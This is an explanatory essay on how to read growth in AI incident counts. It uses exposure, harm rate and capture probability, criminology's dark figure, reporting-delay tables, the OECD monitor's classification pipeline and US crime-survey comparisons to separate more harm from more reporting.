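# Do rising AI incident counts mean more harm or more reporting?

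## What an incident count measures, and what can make it rise

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a phone fraud using a cloned voice, and a helpline chatbot advising people with eating disorders to diet. Several groups have started public lists of such events since 2018, drawn mostly from press reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). These lists include the AI Incident Database, edited by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

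TIME reported that entries in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. TIME attributed part of the rise to heavier press coverage, but it is hard to say how much. Criminologists have long faced the same problem with crime figures. Police figures for burglary rise when burglars become more active, but also when there are more houses to burgle or when more householders report burglaries to the police.

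### Three factors in one number

If a count is up by half in a year, what has grown? Three quantities multiply to give the count for any period:

count = exposure × harm rate × capture probability

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in units such as miles driven, users or conversations. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The capture probability is the chance that a harmful event is recorded in the list. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors and says that a raw count does not separate them.

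A hypothetical chatbot holds 10 million conversations in its first year. One in every 10,000 causes harm, and one in ten of those reaches the list, so there are 1,000 harmful conversations and an incident count of 100. Each of the other rows shows a possible second year.

| | Conversations | Harmful per 10,000 | Harmful events | Capture probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
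| More use | 15 million | 1 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| More danger | 10 million | 1.5 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| More notice | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| All three change | 15 million | 0.5 | 750 | 20% | 150 |

In the last row, the chatbot is half as dangerous as before and does 25% less harm in total, but the incident count still rises by 50%.

The formula is correct only if every captured event makes exactly one entry. Real lists can have fewer entries than events, or more. The editors of the AI Incident Database cannot index every repetition of the same failure, so McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed filing an event with the same system, causes and kind of harm as a "variant" of the incident already listed. Mengesha and colleagues found single entries in that database that stood for hundreds of harms. The OECD monitor,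 by contrast, can count one event more than once. It attaches news articles to an event for four days, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that later articles are likely to register as a separate event. A false allegation adds an entry when no harm occurred. In a trend, a change in how often any of these things happens looks the same as a change in capture probability.

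### From event to entry

An event has to pass several steps to be counted, so its capture probability is the product of the chances of passing each one. Someone must notice the harm, but a person wrongly refused a loan by a model may see only the refusal, not the error. Someone must then recognise AI as the cause, which a fraud victim who heard a convincing voice on the phone may be unable to do. A record, such as a log, recording or screenshot, has to survive, and someone who holds it has to disclose it. The keeper of the list then has to pick up the story, and the event has to fit the list's definition of an incident.

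Criminologists group such steps under two headings, reporting and recording. Reporting happens when a victim, witness, company or journalist makes an event known. Recording happens when the record's keeper decides to enter it, and under which category. In *The Dark Figure of Crime*, a chapter of an Open Oregon criminology textbook, Taryn VanderPyl writes that thieves broke into her car more than ten times. She reported only the first break-in, because new locks cost less than her insurance deductible and a police report pushed up her premium, so the police could not record the rest. McGregor and colleagues describe a failure at the recording stage. The AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but its editors held them back until someone could point to a known misidentification of a Palestinian.

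Reporting an incident to a regulator does not put it on a public list. The EU AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it gives none of them a mandate to pool or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI developers does not require public disclosure either. The public lists therefore rely on the press. The OECD monitor searches a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, so it cannot include an event that no outlet covers. The size of the AI Incident Database also depends partly on how much time a few people can spare. Anyone may submit a report, but Richards and colleagues found that most submitters have sent just one, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, have sent hundreds.

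Definitions settle the last step, and they differ. For the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an AI incident an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
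- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Perset and Aranda count a near miss, such as a robotaxi stopping just short of a cyclist, as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident. Richards and colleagues note that the database also defines "harm" loosely, asking contributors only for a plausible argument that harm occurred. As of July 2025 there was still no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

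Because the chances multiply, small increases at each step can raise the count a lot. If each of the six steps lets through 70% of the events that reach it, about 12% of harmful events end up on the list. If each step lets through 75%, the share is about 18%, so the count rises by half with no change in harm. It would be enough for victims to be slightly more alert, reporters slightly keener and the definition slightly looser, and people working at any one step might not notice much difference.

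Some harms pass all six steps within hours. When a driverless car injures someone on a city street, witnesses can see that it has no driver, cameras record the collision, and an injury fits everyone's definition. A hiring model that marks down older applicants for three years may hurt far more people, but the harm isn't tied to a particular day, and each applicant has a rejection letter and nothing to compare it to. Mengesha and colleagues describe news-based lists as tilted towards acute, dramatic events reported in English and away from chronic and diffuse ones. Harms that people suffer in private, such as a bad answer to someone who confides in a chatbot about suicide, rarely become public unless they lead to physical injury or a lawsuit.

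### The dark figure

Criminologists call the events that happened but are missing from the record the dark figure. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet worried about this problem in 1831, before it had that name. He conceded that the tables of the French criminal courts covered only the crimes "known and judged" out of a total nobody could know. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (English edition 1984), he therefore assumed "a relationship pretty nearly invariable" between the recorded crimes and the total. If that relationship did not exist, he wrote, everything people had so far concluded from crime statistics would be false and absurd.

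This is the constant-ratio assumption, but Quetelet thought the ratio varied by crime. In a well-policed society, almost every murder comes to light, but poisonings may not, and a great many thefts never do. He thought the ratio depended on how active the justice system was, how well offenders hid, how reluctant victims were to complain, and whether they knew they had been wronged. He claimed only that the ratio stays the same as long as those causes do. As evidence, he pointed to the regularity of the court figures. Each year, roughly 7,000 people came before the French assize courts, which convicted 61 in every 100.

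Zauberman and Robert (2011), in *Sur l'évolution de la statistique criminelle*, a history of crime measurement, relay the objection that a few years of steady proportions between one stage of the justice system and the next are no reason to believe in a steady proportion between crimes known and crimes committed. A court with a fixed number of judges might try the same number of people each year however many crimes were committed. Criminologists nonetheless assumed, with little argument until the 1960s, that known crimes were a steady proportion of all crimes. In a 1907 thesis at the University of Erlangen, Shigema Oba, a Tokyo police director, called the unrecorded crimes the *Dunkelziffer*, which he presented as a translation of the English "dark number". Zauberman and Robert think the phrase did harm because it let people acknowledge the missing crimes and then carry on using the counts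 as before. The OECD similarly cautions that its AI incident monitor probably holds only a subset of all incidents and hazards. That is a fair warning about the level of the count, but it doesn't help interpret the trend.

In 1963 the American sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel argued that official statistics are a product of the agencies that keep them. *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, a set of notes on their article at djjr-courses, distinguishes the processes that produce behaviour from those that produce rates of behaviour, which need not be the same. On this view, a jump in recorded drug offences is primarily evidence about the activity of police squads, and only secondarily about drug use.

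Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, described two camps. "Realists" wanted data that covered as much of the real crime as possible. "Institutionalists" held that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of society's organised response to it. Biderman and Reiss concluded that the main question about any new method is which crimes it tends to reveal, rather than how many. They applied this to surveys too, since surveys also involve sorting and interpreting what people report. The same question applies to AI incident counts. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to the news articles it already uses. Each new source will reveal some missing harms, favour certain kinds of harm, and make the count jump when it is added.

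The institutionalist position is strongest where the harm is a matter of law. Courts partly decide whether training a model on copyrighted books infringes anyone's rights, and until they rule, there is no settled number of such harms. The position is much weaker for injuries, because a pedestrian hit by a car is hurt whether or not anyone records it. There is a true number of people injured this way each year, so a count of them can be accurate or inaccurate.

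Crime estimates for England and Wales suggest that the ratio can change. ADR UK's *Measuring the dark figure of crime* estimates that the dark figure rose in 180 of 348 local authority districts between 2011 and 2017. That split is weak evidence of change, because random error around a constant ratio would also send about half the districts up and half down. The ten most populous districts provide better evidence, since estimates for large places should contain less noise. The dark figure fell in nine of them and rose only in Liverpool.

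### When a bias cancels out

Quetelet's assumption matters so much because of a simple piece of algebra. Write N for the number of harmful events in a year (exposure times harm rate), p for the capture probability and C for the count, so that C = p × N. The growth of the count from year one to year two is then

C₂ / C₁ = (p₂ / p₁) × (N₂ / N₁)

If p is the same in both years, the first fraction equals one, and the count grows exactly as fast as the harm, whether the list catches half of all events or one in a thousand. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than levels, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. But the list still understates the absolute increase. If it catches one event in ten, it will show only a tenth of the additional victims.

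If p changes, the first fraction stays in the result, and a small change in p has a larger effect on the count when p is low. Going from 2% to 3% raises the count by half, even though the list still misses 97% of events. A list that already caught 60% of events would have to catch 90% to show the same increase. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AI databases hold only a fraction of all AI harms, so a modest change in attention could change their counts substantially.

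An analyst who cannot measure p may still be able to estimate an upper limit on how much it rose. If p rose by no more than a fifth and the count grew by half, then harmful events grew by at least a quarter, since 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25. This conclusion depends on having good reasons for the limit.

The count can also rise without any increase in total harm, even if the capture probability for each kind of harm stays the same, because the mix can shift towards the kinds that newspapers cover. For example, if a list captures 18% of sudden, public harms and 2% of slow, private ones, 500 of each produce a count of 100. If there are 800 of the sudden kind and 200 of the slow kind the next year, the count rises to 148, although the total is still 1,000 events.

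### More harm, or more danger per use

Even a complete list of incidents would leave two questions that people often treat as one, whether total harm is rising and whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use. If use doubles while harm per use falls by a quarter, total harm rises by half even though each use is safer. A hospital or victims' charity planning for next year needs to know the total, while someone choosing between two products or judging whether a safeguard worked needs the rate. Mengesha and colleagues use the label "mitigating" for rising exposure combined with falling harm per use, and warn that absolute harm can still be large and growing in such cases.

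Dividing the count by the number of users adjusts for exposure, but the result still depends on both the harm rate and the probability that an incident is captured, so a burst of press interest will still make the product look more dangerous. The unit of exposure also matters. If every user starts holding twice as many conversations and the risk in each conversation stays the same, harm per user doubles while harm per conversation stays flat.

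There may be no sound denominator for deliberate misuse. For voice-clone fraud, it would be the number of people fraudsters try to deceive, but fraudsters do not disclose their attempts, and most failed ones go unreported. The general population is an easy substitute, but it hardly changes from year to year, so the resulting rate rises in step with total fraud and does not show whether each attempt has become more likely to succeed.

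## News-based counts: the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both start from news articles. People decide what enters the database, whereas the monitor uses language models to select its entries. In spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor 14,530 incidents and hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues. By early December the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave a total of about 19,565. Both lists have grown fast, and both can gain entries for reasons unrelated to harm.

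### From submission to entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database usually begins when someone reads an article about an AI system going wrong and sends in the link. Most contributors don't search for incidents, according to the database's correspondence with Mengesha and colleagues. A few set up keyword alerts, or use Google Translate and language models to follow the foreign press. An editor then checks the article against the database's definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The editor adds the article to the existing entry if the event is already listed, and otherwise creates a new entry with a number, a title and a date.

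By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions. Anonymous contributors sent 934, and 123 named people sent the other 4,932, an average of 40 each. A few people who sent hundreds raise that average. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted 96 named submitters and a little over 750 incidents. The number of incidents has since nearly doubled, while the number of named submitters has grown by 28%. New volunteers are therefore probably not the main reason for the growth in incidents, which could still come from more harm, more articles or longer hours by the same few people.

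Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Because one entry can cover thousands of people, a year with few entries can have more victims than a year with many. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm has no clear end because many of the children went into foster care. The editors could have made thousands of entries, but they made one. They also made one entry for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes, and one, in July 2026, for Discord's moderation system wrongly banning more than 8,000 users.

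### The Kosovo cluster

Editors added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. Some of them came from local news coverage in Kosovo, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Atherton, who edits the database, had seen reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election in June. He then looked more closely at the local press and searched its older coverage for incidents that media outside the country had ignored.

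Fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Six of those incidents happened in 2025. The earliest of the six was a fake video of a politician that circulated after parliament elected a speaker in August. The search also changed the apparent mix of harms. Atherton sorted the new entries into ten themes, and political manipulation came second with 25 entries, behind scams with 27. Fourteen of the 25 came from Kosovo, and without them the theme would have tied for sixth.

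Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. The previous batch similarly came from concentrated searches of Balkan and Southeastern European news sites and fact-checking services, which Atherton (2026) described in the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April. The searches found scam videos that imitated Croatian public figures, the earliest from 2023, and fake medical advertisements in Bulgaria from 2024. Such searches make the database more representative of the world, because its sources lean towards English. But they also raise the chance that incidents in one region are recorded within a few weeks, and on a chart of new entries that looks exactly like a wave of harm in the Balkans.

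Counts can also fall when less effort goes into collecting reports. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, noticed that the database took in fewer reports in 2022. They attributed this to limited data collection rather than a real decline, though they did not show how they knew. If they are right, 2022 is a poor year to measure growth from. The 50% annual rise that TIME reported starts in 2022, so part of it may come from data collection recovering.

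### The totals in Stanford's AI Index

Most people meet the database's figures through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023, which Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, described as a rise of 32.3%. A year later Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, gave 233 incidents for 2024, a rise of 56.4%. The third edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), gave 362 for 2025. The percentages make it possible to work out totals for earlier years that the text does not state:

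| Edition | Latest year | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (2023) | 93 (2022, implied) | 32% |
| 2025 | 233 (2024) | 149 (2023, implied) | 56% |
| 2026 | 362 (2025) | 233 (2024) | 55% |

The total for 2023 is 123 in one edition and 149 in the next. Editors added the extra 26 incidents from 2023, an increase of 21%, after the earlier count. According to footnotes in the 2025 and 2026 editions, totals for past years keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes the same caveat with the 2025 edition's figures.

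Readers can easily miss the revision and compare the headline totals from each edition, 123 and 233, which gives 89% growth in incidents in 2024. Taking both years from the 2025 edition gives 56%, and the 26 late entries account for the whole difference. Reporting delay also biases the smaller figure, even though both of its totals come from a single source.

### Completing the recent past

Reporting delay is the time between an event and its entry in the record. Atherton lists the event date for almost all of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, so it is possible to see how long the delays are:

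| When the event happened | Entries added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Only 56 of the 148 incidents happened in the quarter they were added to the database. A chart by entry date would therefore make most of them look more recent than they were. A chart by incident date avoids this, but its last few bars will always be too short because editors haven't yet found many of the recent incidents.

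The remedy is a table with event dates down the side and entry dates across the top. Insurers use such tables to estimate claims that customers have yet to file, and epidemiologists use them to estimate how many people fell ill last week. Here is an invented database at the end of 2025, with the running total for each year's events:

| Year of event | Entered by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
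|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 140 | 210 | |
| 2025 | 180 | | |

After adjusting for late entries, incidents in this database rose by an estimated 40% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, although the unadjusted counts show a 14% fall in 2025. At the end of 2025, the database would list 165 incidents for 2023, 210 for 2024 and 180 for 2025, with more entries still to come for the last two years. The combined count for 2023 and 2024 grew from 240 to 360 in the year after the events, a factor of 1.5. The 2023 count then grew from 150 to 165 the year after that, a factor of 1.1. Applying these factors to the incomplete counts gives 210 × 1.1 = 231 incidents for 2024 and 180 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 297 for 2025.

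The same table shows which comparisons are reliable. Comparing the totals for 2023 and 2024 on the same day gives 165 and 210, a rise of 27%, which is too low because editors have had less time to work on 2024. Mixing editions, by comparing the first total for 2023 with the later total for 2024, gives 100 and 210, a rise of 110%, which is far too high because the 2023 total was less complete. Comparing totals of the same age, 100 and 140, gives the correct 40%, provided the editors work through each year's events at the same pace.

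The AI Index's 123 and 233 are both first totals, published about equally long after the year they cover. The 89% is closer to the truth if editors took as long to add 2024's incidents as 2023's, even though it mixes editions. The 56% is closer if the 26 late entries for 2023 came from an unusual effort to catch up. The published editions aren't enough to tell which is right, but the editors post downloadable snapshots of the whole database, and an analyst could use a series of them to build the table with real data.

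Stanford HAI most likely reused an old total for 2024 when it compared that year with 2025. It reported 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, the same 2024 figure it had published a year earlier, although the database was probably still gaining events from 2024. Going by the two roundups, editors added at least twelve 2024 events between February and July 2026 alone, and it would be strange if they had added none in the year before that.

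That may have made the comparison fairer. Comparing the first totals for each year gives growth of 55%, which is fair if reporting delays did not change. If the 2024 total had later grown by 21%, as the 2023 total did, it would have reached 282, and the increase to 362 would have been only 28%.

The 362 is already out of date. Editors added another 41 events from 2025 between May and July 2026, which brings the year's total to at least 403 unless they also removed or redated some entries. Growth from the printed 233 to 403 would be 73%, and the additional 18 percentage points would come from the extra months editors had spent on 2025. Even counts made at about the same time differ slightly. Early in 2026, TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews had counted 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI.

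A correction for delay depends on the old pattern continuing, and the Kosovo search broke it by adding six events from 2025 in a single project. A correction based on the table would count them as normal backlog and predict a similar number of late arrivals for 2026. Uncertain dates are also a problem. The editors dated one new entry, about a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager, 13 July 2026. Two others have the date 1 January 2020, probably a placeholder. Even a perfect correction would only give the total that the editors will eventually reach, which leaves out harm that no newspaper ever reports.

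### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

Delay is a much smaller problem for the OECD, whose software processes each event within four days. The work begins with Event Registry, a commercial service that groups news articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags the event with topics. The OECD takes the events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 of them a day, and they go through four steps:

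1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem to have nothing to do with an incident or hazard.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article, and the event takes the commonest label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a hazard.
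4. Another model, o3-mini, looks at the ten most similar events already in the monitor and decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD's methodology page gives the result as "around 10" incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Both figures are a small share of the 1,000 daily events, so even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose that 10 of those events are real incidents or hazards, and that the models find all of them but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. The monitor would gain about 20 entries a day, half of them mistakes. If AI news then doubled to 2,000 events a day while the number of real incidents or hazards stayed at 10, the monitor would gain about 30 entries a day, a rise of half caused entirely by misclassified harmless news. The OECD does not give an error rate on its methodology page, so the size of this effect is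 unknown.

The OECD's method has also changed. Until November 2024 it used older machine-learning techniques, and it is now relabelling the earlier entries with the language models. Until it finishes, any comparison across that date partly compares two methods. Stanford HAI's monthly chart covers 2020 to January 2026, so it spans the change. The chart's peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and its six-month average of 326 both come from after the change.

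The total grew by roughly 5,000 between spring and December 2026, and it is unclear whether the method changed again in that time. On 2 December, the OECD's methodology page listed no change since November 2024. But the language models' explanations for individual entries refer to two categories missing from that page, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", so the OECD must have revised its instructions to the models without updating the description. The new categories probably lower the count, because the models can put follow-up stories there instead. Nothing on either page dates the revision, so it may have come before the spring.

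Relabelling old entries may also have changed the total, so the 5,000 is not simply a count of new events since the spring. If it were, the monitor would have added about 700 incidents and hazards a month. In spring, 63% of all entries were incidents. At that share, there would be about 440 new incidents a month, a third more than the average of 326 around the turn of the year. But only ten of the twenty entries at the top of the monitor's list in early December were incidents. If half of all new entries were incidents, the monthly figure would be about 350, barely above the earlier average. Neither these twenty entries nor the growth in the total is enough to show which estimate is closer.

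### Warnings, duplicates and composite stories

Eight of the ten hazards among those twenty entries are warnings or forecasts. They include Elon Musk saying that AI could wipe out humanity, the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes, and a stress test published by the credit-rating agency Fitch. The OECD's definition requires that a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident, and it is hard to see how an interview with Musk could do so. If public figures talk more about AI risk, the monitor's hazard count will go up. Anyone using the monitor to study harm should leave the hazards out, or at least count them separately.

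Four of the ten incidents are lawsuits or settlements. One is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, which the monitor dates 2 December 2026. Anthropic had announced the settlement in September 2025, and the copying happened before that.

This happens because coverage published after the monitor's four-day window tends to start a new entry. The comparison with similar events should catch some of these, but a summary of a court hearing may not look much like a summary of the death that led to it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident can appear months or years later, as journalists move from first reports to analysis.

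Duplicates distort a trend mainly when the number per new event changes from year to year. Follow-up stories cause such a change because they build up as past events accumulate. A simple example has 100 new incidents a year, each with an even chance of producing one extra entry in each of the next two years, say for a lawsuit and then a verdict. The monitor would record 100 entries in the first year, 150 in the second and 200 in the third. The count would double in two years with no change in harm, then level off. AI litigation is young enough that the real count may still be rising for this reason.

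Other entries come from composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than a particular event. For example, an article might report a psychologists' association's warning that chatbots may harm teenagers. The OECD's software often classifies such articles as incidents.

To see how much duplicates and composites matter, Mengesha and colleagues took one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide or failed to discourage it. They downloaded the relevant American entries from the OECD monitor and ran the same search on the AI Incident Database. They then went through the matches by hand:

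| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |

The raw OECD count rose almost tenfold from 2024 to 2025. After cleaning, it rose from one case to three, and those three involved four people. The number of entries per real case rose from eight to about 26, so duplicates and composites grew much faster than cases. The AI Incident Database had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Only six of its twelve entries for 2025 were individual cases, while three were reports of safety tests and three were composites.

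The counts left after cleaning are too small to show a trend. A rise from one case to three could occur if the harm tripled, stayed the same, or even fell. The topic is also extreme, because a few deaths led to lawsuits that newspapers covered for months. The ratio of entries to events is probably closer to one for an event such as a robot crashing into a bus shelter. Still, the exercise shows that a tenfold rise in the monitor can reflect very few cases, and that someone has to read the entries to find this out.

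Stanford HAI notes that the two databases work differently and that both show "a consistent and sharp increase". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the press, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially. If newspapers became more interested in AI failures, both counts would rise.

Survey results that don't depend on press coverage are more mixed. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about incidents in their own organisations, using the OECD's definition. The share reporting any incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Affected organisations therefore seem to have had more incidents each, though better detection could produce the same answers. The survey is also not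 a direct check on the databases, because most of the scams and deepfakes in them have victims outside any company.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD has its own way of allowing for press attention. The monitor's front page has a chart of incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI-related news events, and a caption saying that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". This sounds reassuring, and the idea behind it is reasonable. If H is the number of news events about AI harm and G is the number of all other AI news events, then

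share = H / (H + G)

When editors decide to run twice as many AI stories of every kind, H and G both double and the share stays the same. The increase in attention cancels out, just as a constant capture probability does in a trend. But the share also falls whenever G grows by itself:

| | Harm (H) | Other AI news (G) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Twice the coverage of everything | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
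| Twice the other news, same harm | 100 | 19,800 | 0.5% |
| Twice the other news, 50% more harm | 150 | 19,800 | 0.75% |

In the last row, harm is up by half, but the share of AI news stories that report incidents is down by a quarter. AI companies now generate many stories about product launches, earnings, fundraising and data centres, and each one lowers that share without reducing harm.

Dividing the incident count by the amount of AI news also doesn't give a harm rate, because news volume is a poor measure of exposure to AI. A crash in AI shares can produce thousands of articles in a week when chatbot use doesn't change, and a familiar chatbot can gain 100 million users without making much news.

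The cancelling works only if attention to harm rises and falls with attention to everything else, and it may not. As a type of harm becomes common, each case is less newsworthy. The first cloned voice that tricks a grandmother out of her savings is national news, but the thousandth may not make the local paper. The capture probability therefore falls, and the share can fall with it while the number of victims grows. Attention can also increase when a single scandal sends reporters looking for similar cases.

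The number of incidents in the OECD monitor equals the number of AI news events multiplied by the share of them that the models label as incidents. If that share has gone down, the number of AI news events must have grown faster than the number of incidents. The whole rise in the OECD's count could then have come from more AI news, with no increase in the proportion about harm. This counts against the idea that journalists have been turning from AI's successes to its failures. It doesn't explain why there is more AI news. One obvious reason is that more people use AI, which would also bring more harm.

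The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and classed each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Shares add up to 100%, so one theme's share can only grow if others shrink. If deepfake entries tripled from 100 to 300 while privacy entries grew from 100 to 150, privacy would fall from half of the two themes' coverage to a third. It would count as declining even though the monitor had recorded 50% more privacy entries.

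## Police records and victim surveys in the United States

Neither of the AI lists shows how many events it misses. For crime, the United States can estimate this by surveying victims. The FBI has collected counts from police forces since 1930, which include a crime only if the police learn of it and record it. In the 1960s a presidential commission paid for pilot surveys that asked households what crimes they had suffered, and Biderman and Reiss both worked on them. These surveys found far more crime than the police had recorded. A permanent survey, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey, followed in 1973. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Department of Justice, runs it, and the Census Bureau does the interviews.

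### How the survey works

The Census Bureau first samples large metropolitan areas, counties and groups of counties, and then picks addresses within them. In a typical year, the sample includes about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in 150,000 households (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). Whether someone reported a burglary to the police does not affect their chance of being selected.

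The Bureau of Justice Statistics keeps a household in the sample for three and a half years and has it interviewed every six months. Each interview covers the six months before the month in which it takes place. The first interview is usually in person, and later ones are in person or by phone.

People often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping. A man whose house was burgled eight months ago may say it happened within the last six. The first interview guards against this because interviewers can later check whether the household has already described a burglary. For decades the bureau used the first interview only for this check and left the crimes reported in it out of the estimates. Since the mid-2000s it has included them, scaled down to allow for misdated events. The statistician Sharon Lohr (2023) points out in *Crime Statistics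 2022* that people new to the sample tend to have higher victimization rates. Telescoping would produce that pattern, but so would fatigue, since people may mention fewer crimes in later interviews once they learn that each one brings more questions.

The interviewer starts with screening questions that use everyday examples to jog the respondent's memory. Each "yes" leads to a detailed report on what happened. The bureau classifies the crime from the answers, because few people know the legal difference between robbery and theft. The examples can become outdated. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the 2024 questionnaire still asked about stolen car stereos, VCRs and compact discs.

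A woman whose partner beats her every week cannot describe each assault separately. If someone has suffered six or more similar crimes and cannot tell them apart, the interviewer fills in one report, on the latest, and notes how many there were. The bureau used to leave such series out of its annual reports. Since 2012 it has counted the number the victim gives, up to ten, so 26 beatings in six months count as ten. The cap undercounts some of the worst abuse, but without it a few very high answers could move the national estimate.

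The interviewer also asks whether the police found out about each crime and, if they didn't, why not. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, expect the police to do nothing or think the matter too trivial. Tapp and Coen estimate that the police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations in 2024.

### From victimization to police count

That last question splits the capture probability into two parts:

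police count = victimizations × share reported × share recorded

In this invented example, crime falls by a tenth while victims become readier to call the police and the police become more diligent about recording:

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victimizations | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | −10% |
| Share reported | 40% | 48% | +20% |
| Reported to police | 400,000 | 432,000 | +8% |
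| Share recorded | 80% | 90% | +12.5% |
| Police count | 320,000 | 388,800 | +21.5% |

Someone with only the police count would conclude that crime had risen by more than a fifth. The first three rows of the table come from a survey. Dividing each police count by the share reported gives 800,000 and 810,000, which still looks like a slight rise, so the share recorded is also needed. That share is the police count divided by the number of crimes that victims say the police knew about.

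That division assumes that the survey and the police cover the same crimes against the same people, which is only roughly true. The survey excludes children under 12, homeless people, prisoners, nursing-home residents, foreign visitors and businesses. In 2020 the police recorded 3.8 serious violent crimes per 1,000 residents, but the survey estimate of crimes reported to them was only 2.4, according to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025). Serious violence here means rape and sexual assault, robbery, and aggravated assault, which is an attack that involves a weapon or causes serious injury. Taken literally, those figures mean that the police recorded 158% of the crimes reported to them. An apparent change in police recording may therefore be a change in the survey's errors, or in violence against people the survey doesn't cover.

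### The recorded rise of the 1970s and 1980s

Between 1973 and 1992, the FBI's violent crime rate rose substantially, while the rate from the national victim survey held steady or fell. O'Brien (1996), in *Police Productivity and Crime Rates*, compared the two and concluded that changes in police agencies had created the upward trend in the FBI's rate. On this account, the police were recording a growing share of violent crime. The spread of emergency phone numbers and computerised records in those decades would plausibly have had that effect.

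Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer (2015), in *When Choice of Data Matters*, found that police records and victim surveys showed similar long-term trends for robbery, burglary and car theft, but not for rape or aggravated assault. They cite an earlier study by Ansari and He, which found that from 1973 to 2008 the correlation between the two series was 0.95 for burglary, 0.83 for robbery and 0.02 for aggravated assault. Rape and aggravated assault more often involve people who know each other, and more often have female victims. People used to be more inclined to treat such attacks as private matters. As that attitude faded, more victims would have called the police and more officers would have filed a report, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

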